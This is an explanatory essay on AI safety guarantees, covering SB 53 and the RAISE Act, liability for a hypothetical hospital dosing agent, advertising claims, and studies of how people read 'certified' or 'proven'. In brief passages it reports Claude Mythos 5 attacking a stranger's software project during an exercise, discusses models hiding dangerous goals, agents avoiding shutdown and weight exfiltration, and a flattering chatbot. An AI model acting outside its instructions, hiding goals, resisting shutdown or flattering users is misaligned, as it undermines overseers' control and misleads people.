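California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates what developers publish but sets no limit on risk. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so one overdose in a hospital wouldn't count.

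Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The large companies also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The exception matters for claims such as Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide dangerous goals. If such a judgement proved wrong, the company would not have broken the law as long as it had reasonable grounds for it. A company that wrote "we found no evidence" while knowing that its search had skipped half the relevant records would face much greater legal risk.

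A large developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 makes a promise enforceable while it stands, but doesn't stop the company from replacing it with a weaker one. Critics could reasonably argue that this encourages companies to promise less. The law's defenders can answer that having to explain a change publicly also discourages companies from weakening their promises, and that legislators who don't know what level of risk is achievable may do better to start by requiring honesty.

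New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, with duties to publish a framework and avoid misleading statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

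### One overdose under three standards

Suppose the hospital's agent reads a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms and orders more than twice the safe dose, and the child suffers permanent harm. Whether the supplier is responsible depends on the legal standard.

Under a reasonable-care standard, the question is whether the supplier took the precautions that a careful company would have taken. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

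B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a program that compares each child's weight with their age would cost €20,000 a year and prevent one such overdose every 20 years. If the harm amounts to €2 million, the expected loss is €100,000 a year, so leaving out the program was careless. If it would have cost €500,000 a year, the supplier would probably not be liable, though the child would be no better off. Courts seldom do the arithmetic so explicitly, but they weigh the same things.

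An acceptable-risk standard, such as Article 9, applies before anyone is hurt. Suppose the supplier had set a limit of 1 such overdose in a million orders, and a regulator had accepted it. At 7,000 orders a week, the hospital should then expect one about every three years, so a single case doesn't show that the supplier broke the rules. But if an overdose happened in the first week, the regulator should be suspicious, because the chance of that is only 0.7% if the true rate is 1 in a million.

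Strict liability doesn't depend on how careful the supplier was. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement a new directive on defective products, which explicitly covers software. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court would probably expect a medical agent to tell pounds from kilograms. The supplier could not escape liability simply by showing that it had followed a harmonised standard.

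The same evidence is useful in different ways under each standard. A log showing that engineers considered the units problem and added a check helps prove reasonable care. A statistical bound helps show that a risk is acceptable. Under strict liability the bound is no defence, but the supplier can use it to estimate what the liability might cost. At 1 overdose in a million orders and €2 million per overdose, the expected liability from this hospital would be about €730,000 a year, which the supplier could insure against or add to its price.

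### When a claim becomes a liability

A supplier's brochure can also create a warranty. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a seller creates an express warranty by making a factual statement or promise about goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't need to use the word "guarantee" or intend to give one. Courts have often applied these rules to software, but whether they apply to online services is less settled.

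Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, and it creates no warranty. "The smartest agent in healthcare" is probably puffery. "Fewer than 1 overdose in 1,000 orders" is a factual claim, and if it is false the hospital may be able to sue for breach of warranty. "Assured against overdoses" is somewhere between the two, and a court would look at what else the supplier told the hospital. A seller can't always dismiss a bold promise as puffery. In 1892 an English court ordered the maker of the Carbolic Smoke Ball to pay a customer £100, because its advertisement had promised that sum to anyone who caught influenza after using the product as directed. The advertisement also said that the company had put £1,000 in the bank to show it was sincere.

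This gives suppliers an incentive to make empty boasts, because a careful claim with a number in it is riskier for them. Advertising law partly corrects this. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims, stated or implied, that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Stating a condition in small print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

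The FTC's 2025 case against Workado shows how a missing condition can mislead buyers. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, although Workado had told customers that the model was developed using a wide range of material. The final order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

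A Texas case is closer to the hospital's. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied breaking the law but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises. The state published no measured rate to compare with the claim. By the 3/n rule, supporting the claim at 95% confidence would require 300,000 correctly graded summaries with no severe errors.

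In the EU, advertising can also affect which safety duties apply. A high-risk system's risks depend partly on its intended purpose. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes what the supplier writes in "promotional or sales materials and statements". A supplier whose brochure shows the agent on a children's ward will struggle to argue later that it never intended the agent for children.

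### What survives in a summary

Companies risk a lawsuit if they overstate a guarantee, but experts who advise governments usually don't. Their advice reaches ministers mostly as summaries, and the conditions on a guarantee are often the first details cut.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in April 2025, says that formal verification provides a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The claim is correct, but only with that qualification. If "given specified assumptions" were dropped, a minister would read, under a heading about AI systems, that formal verification provides a 100% guarantee. Only the next paragraph limits the claim to AI-written code and the software around a model, and adds that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

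The *Singapore Consensus* defines a safety case as a structured argument for why a system poses "an acceptably low level of risk", but doesn't specify where or for what the system will be used. The British defence standard that Feakins and colleagues quote does include this condition, requiring an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". They trace the newer definition to two papers on AI safety, both of which mentioned how or where a developer deploys the system. The hospital's safety case covered adult wards with a pharmacist on duty. Under the shorter definition, someone could easily take it to cover the children's ward too.

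A more recent example is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda for governments and companies. Its section on formal verification begins by saying that the method guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". This is wrong even for ordinary software, because a specification may not match what people intended, as in the reactor accident. The section later says, accurately, that formal verification "cannot eliminate all risks" but can secure many vulnerable components.

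The executive summary covers all this in one table row, which recommends "provable security mechanisms" against specific dangerous actions. "Specific" is an improvement on "exactly as intended", but the row leaves out the proofs' limits: they depend on the hardware, the specification and there being no other route to the same harm. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded a company whose products are closely aligned with the advice on verification, and that independent reviewers received this disclosure before assessing the report. This connection is another reason to state the limits next to the claim, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

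One of the agenda's suggested projects offers a much better model for such claims. It is a verified network that would stop an AI agent from uploading more than a set amount of data. If the limit were 1 gigabyte a day and a company's model took up 1,000 gigabytes, an agent would need at least 1,000 days to send out a full copy through that network. A summary could state the whole guarantee in one sentence: "An agent cannot send out more than 1 gigabyte a day through this network, provided that the hardware works and the limit covers every connection." This is longer than "provable", but a minister could understand it and ask an engineer whether the conditions hold.

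### "Acceptable" and "always"

Politicians tend to use stronger words than lawyers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Earlier that month the presidents of the US and China had discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

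A commitment to "always" keep control of AI allows no failures and has no end date. One clear loss of control would show that a country had broken the commitment, but no number of years without one could show that the country would keep it in the future. If the commitment is instead to keep risk "acceptable", a regulator can check whether a company set a threshold, tested against it and recorded who accepted the remaining risk. But one accident seldom proves a breach, and a company under pressure can argue for a looser threshold.

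Supporters of "always" could say that it is a rule, not a prediction. Laws against murder set no acceptable murder rate, and nobody thinks they are pointless because murders still happen. This is a fair defence, but a rule still needs a definition of what breaks it. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise in July. Humans had lost control if "control" means that AI never acts outside its instructions, but probably not if it means that people can stop a system once they notice a problem.

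The *Singapore Consensus* defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, a definition that governments could test. It also cites a principle from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, which it interprets to mean that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls for safety guarantees to be possible. If so, people overseeing systems more capable than themselves would have no realistic hope of guaranteeing that those systems always behave safely. But the principle is less restrictive for narrow goals. The hospital's gate is far simpler than the agent, yet it can block every order above the limit because it needs only one response to all of them.

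Some parts of human control could therefore come close to "always". Engineers could prove that an agent can take no further action through a particular system once someone has withdrawn its permission, provided the hardware works as expected and the agent has no other route into the system. For the rest, governments would need the kind of evidence that supports "acceptable". They could require developers to shut down running agents in unannounced drills, record how long each shutdown took, and report every case in which an agent acted without permission. If 300 randomly chosen drills all succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that shutdowns fail less than 1% of the time under similar conditions, though this would not apply to an agent that was trying to avoid being shut down.

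## How the public understands "proven", "certified" and "safe"

A government inspector can ask whether the conditions on a guarantee hold, but a patient is more likely to see a single word, such as "certified", on a leaflet. Advertising law can punish a seller for misleading people, but usually only after those people have acted on the claim. Psychologists have tested what people infer from such words, mostly by describing imaginary AI systems to them and asking how much they would trust those systems.

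### Certification labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about a label that an independent committee awards after an audit, and rated the same systems again, imagining that each had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. The standardised effects on trust and willingness to use the systems ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, which is small to medium by psychologists' conventions. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing the label, and participants could easily guess what the researchers expected, so the real effect may be smaller.

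The label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" includes keeping the service running, but the label doesn't measure how often the AI is right. Some participants in the study's 12 interviews noticed this and warned that the label could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet 71% said they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI that had it.

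Randomly assigning people to see a label or not gives better evidence. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues did this in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), in experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people. The largest used a sample that broadly matched the UK population. Trust in a labelled system's competence averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.27 for the same system without a label. The gap is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Part of the gap may reflect suspicion of the unlabelled system, because the researchers told the comparison group that it had not received a label. The effect was about as large for music recommendation systems as for systems that screen job applicants. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted a different, unlabelled one slightly less than other people did (3.92 compared with 4.21).

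A missing label doesn't always count against a product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with traffic-light labels for low, medium or high trustworthiness. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium one.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants understood seals for formal verification the least but wanted verification the most.

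Labels may matter most before people have experience of a system. In a study of 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations, certification at first raised trust and made people less vigilant, but both effects faded with use, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the research. If hospital staff reacted the same way, they would check a certified agent least carefully in its first weeks, when they know least about its mistakes.

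### "Formally proven"

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested the strongest kind of claim, that a system has been formally proven to work correctly. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing up to €100,000 of an inheritance through an adviser. One group was told nothing about the quality of its automated adviser. A second was told that TÜV, a German inspection body known for testing cars, had certified the automated adviser, and a third that it had been formally proven to work correctly using mathematical methods. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

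Average trust in the three automated advisers was almost the same, at 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 on a five-point scale, with the proven one lowest. People invested slightly more with the proven adviser on average, but the difference could easily be chance. The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better (3.30, compared with 2.95 for the adviser with no quality information). The researchers did not explain formal verification in any detail or test whether these people really understood more.

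Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain, so the average person in that group trusted their adviser more than about 89% of those told of a loss. The researchers had told everyone that market conditions were partly responsible for these returns. The proof also covered only whether the adviser followed its client's risk preferences, which an adviser can do perfectly and still lose money.

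### Car names, climate reports and statistics

Older research on other subjects offers useful analogies, but none of it tested a safety guarantee for a modern AI system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit funded by car insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers in late 2018, asking each about two randomly chosen systems that help with steering and speed. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For every other name, the figure was 33% or lower.

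All the systems required drivers to stay attentive. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", but the IIHS concluded that this message had not reached everyone (Lahucik, 2019, *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety*). Some drivers may have known about Tesla's cars from the news, so the name might not explain the whole gap. In a later survey of owners, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, the IIHS also blamed design and advertising. Commercials for Cadillac's Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song.

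People misunderstand words for probability in a different way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives these words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understood these terms in the panel's 2007 report, and later repeated the work in 24 countries. People consistently chose probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended.

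The name "Autopilot" made people too confident, but vague probability words can make a strong assurance sound weak. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide dangerous goals. If it meant a chance of less than 10%, many readers probably took the risk to be higher.

Experts can also misread numbers. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology to judge six statements about a confidence interval, a range calculated from a sample. All six were false by the standard definition. The researchers accepted an average of 3.45, about as many as first-year students with no training in statistics, who accepted 3.51. Critics have since argued that some of the statements are defensible under another interpretation of probability and that the question format may have exaggerated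 the errors.

After an agent places 3,000 orders without an overdose, its supplier can tell the hospital with 95% confidence that its overdose rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% describes how reliably the test catches a bad agent, but people often misread it as the chance that this particular agent is good. That chance also depends on how common good agents are. Suppose 1,000 different agents take the test, of which 10 never order an overdose and 990 do so on average once in 1,000 orders. The 10 safe agents all pass, and so do about 49 of the others, by luck. About five in six of the agents that pass therefore don't meet the supplier's claim.

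### Why people infer too much

The best-supported explanation is that people assume a certificate for one property also covers others. In the Swiss survey, a label mainly about data and service standards made people more willing to trust an AI's diagnosis. Tausch and colleagues cite a similar finding from the early days of online shopping, when a seal for a shop's business and security practices raised customers' expectations of its products. Experts can make the same mistake. Tausch and colleagues write that a robo-adviser with a proof about its clients' risk preferences "can be employed in real world safely", but the proof doesn't cover the quality of the investments or the security of the accounts.

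People also drop conditions when they retell a claim. The notes for a podcast episode, Bowne and Spindler's *Formally Verified Code* (2026), describe the lean-zip library as "guaranteed by Lean to be entirely free of implementation bugs". The library's main theorem covered only compressing data and getting it back. The next paragraph does explain that the bugs were outside the verified code, but someone who repeated only the quoted line would pass on a false claim. A few examples show that this happens, but not how often. An experiment could pass a guarantee along a chain of people and count how many of its conditions remain at the end.

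A third explanation is that people overvalue the complete absence of risk. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers cut both probabilities to a quarter, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. A patient might likewise value a promise of no overdoses far more than a promise of one in a million. But Kahneman and Tversky's participants were choosing between sums of money, and the words "formally proven" didn't raise trust in Tausch and colleagues' study, so this explanation is still mostly a guess for AI guarantees.

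### When one failure discredits a guarantee

People can also dismiss a guarantee because of a failure it never covered. kirancodes's headline about finding a bug in lean-zip after Lean had proved it correct invited this reaction. A commenter on bumbledraven's forum post *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) objected that the title was unjustified because both bugs were outside the proofs. The commenter is right about what was proved, but a buyer still has good reason to care about bugs in the rest of the product.

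*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, found that people's trust in the labels was fragile once some were wrong. It also cites earlier research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same error.

Tausch and colleagues tested whether a broken promise damages trust more when the promise was stronger, and found no clear sign that it does. Trust fell after a loss whether or not the adviser had a certificate or a proof. A supplier that advertises a proof may therefore face no extra backlash when something goes wrong, but the proof may not protect its reputation either, even if all the proof's conditions held.

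### Better wording

Putting numbers beside words is the remedy with the best evidence. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that this doubled the share of readers who interpreted the IPCC's most extreme terms as officially defined. Even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave answers that matched the official meaning, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told them that people may have let their own opinions about the climate influence their answers. Budescu (2016) also advised the IPCC to let scientists give a narrower range where the evidence supports one, such as "likely (65–75%)".

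Stating who did the checking can help too, since Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals worked only for people who trusted the issuer. People in the Swiss interviews wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company. But a trusted name can make an irrelevant certificate more persuasive. For example, TÜV has a reputation for inspecting cars, which is little evidence that it can judge an investment adviser.

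Adding detail to a label doesn't necessarily improve understanding. In one of de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust by about half a point more than a plain label, even though it gave no evidence of how well the system met them. Most of these studies measure how much people trust a system, not whether their trust matches how well it works, so they can't show whether a label informs people or merely reassures them.

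Researchers have done much less to test whether it helps to say what a guarantee leaves out. Tausch and colleagues told people with the certified adviser that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly, and people with the proven one that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. These caveats might explain why neither adviser gained any trust, but we can't tell from this experiment because nobody saw a version without them.

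The closest test of a warning is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A notice that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference. Stronger labels, which disclosed the flattery or its effects, lowered trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations and had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

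### Rewriting the hospital's leaflet

Suppose the hospital's leaflet for patients on its adult wards states: "Our certified AI orders your medicines, and it is proven safe." A patient could reasonably conclude that nobody needs to check anything. The hospital could write this instead:

> An AI system orders some of the medicines on this ward. A separate program blocks any single dose above the limit in our dose table. Independent engineers have proved that this program applies the limit correctly, but it can't detect a wrong weight in your records or a dangerous combination of medicines. Our pharmacists checked 3,000 of the AI's orders and found no overdoses. A test of this size can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about one overdose a day in this hospital. The AI's certificate covers how its maker manages quality, not how often the AI is right. Please check your recorded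 weight with a nurse, and tell us about every medicine you take.

The new version leaves out "safe" and "95% confidence", which readers are likely to misunderstand, and gives the rate in a form patients can picture. Unlike Tesla's manual, it puts each limit next to the claim it qualifies. It also includes steps for patients to take to address two of the gaps.

Nobody has tested this wording, but the hospital could do so cheaply by giving each version to 50 patients and asking whether the blocking program would detect a wrong weight. If 30% answered correctly after reading the old leaflet and 60% after reading the new one, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The hospital should judge the leaflet by those answers and not by how much patients trust the AI, because a more accurate leaflet might well lower their trust.
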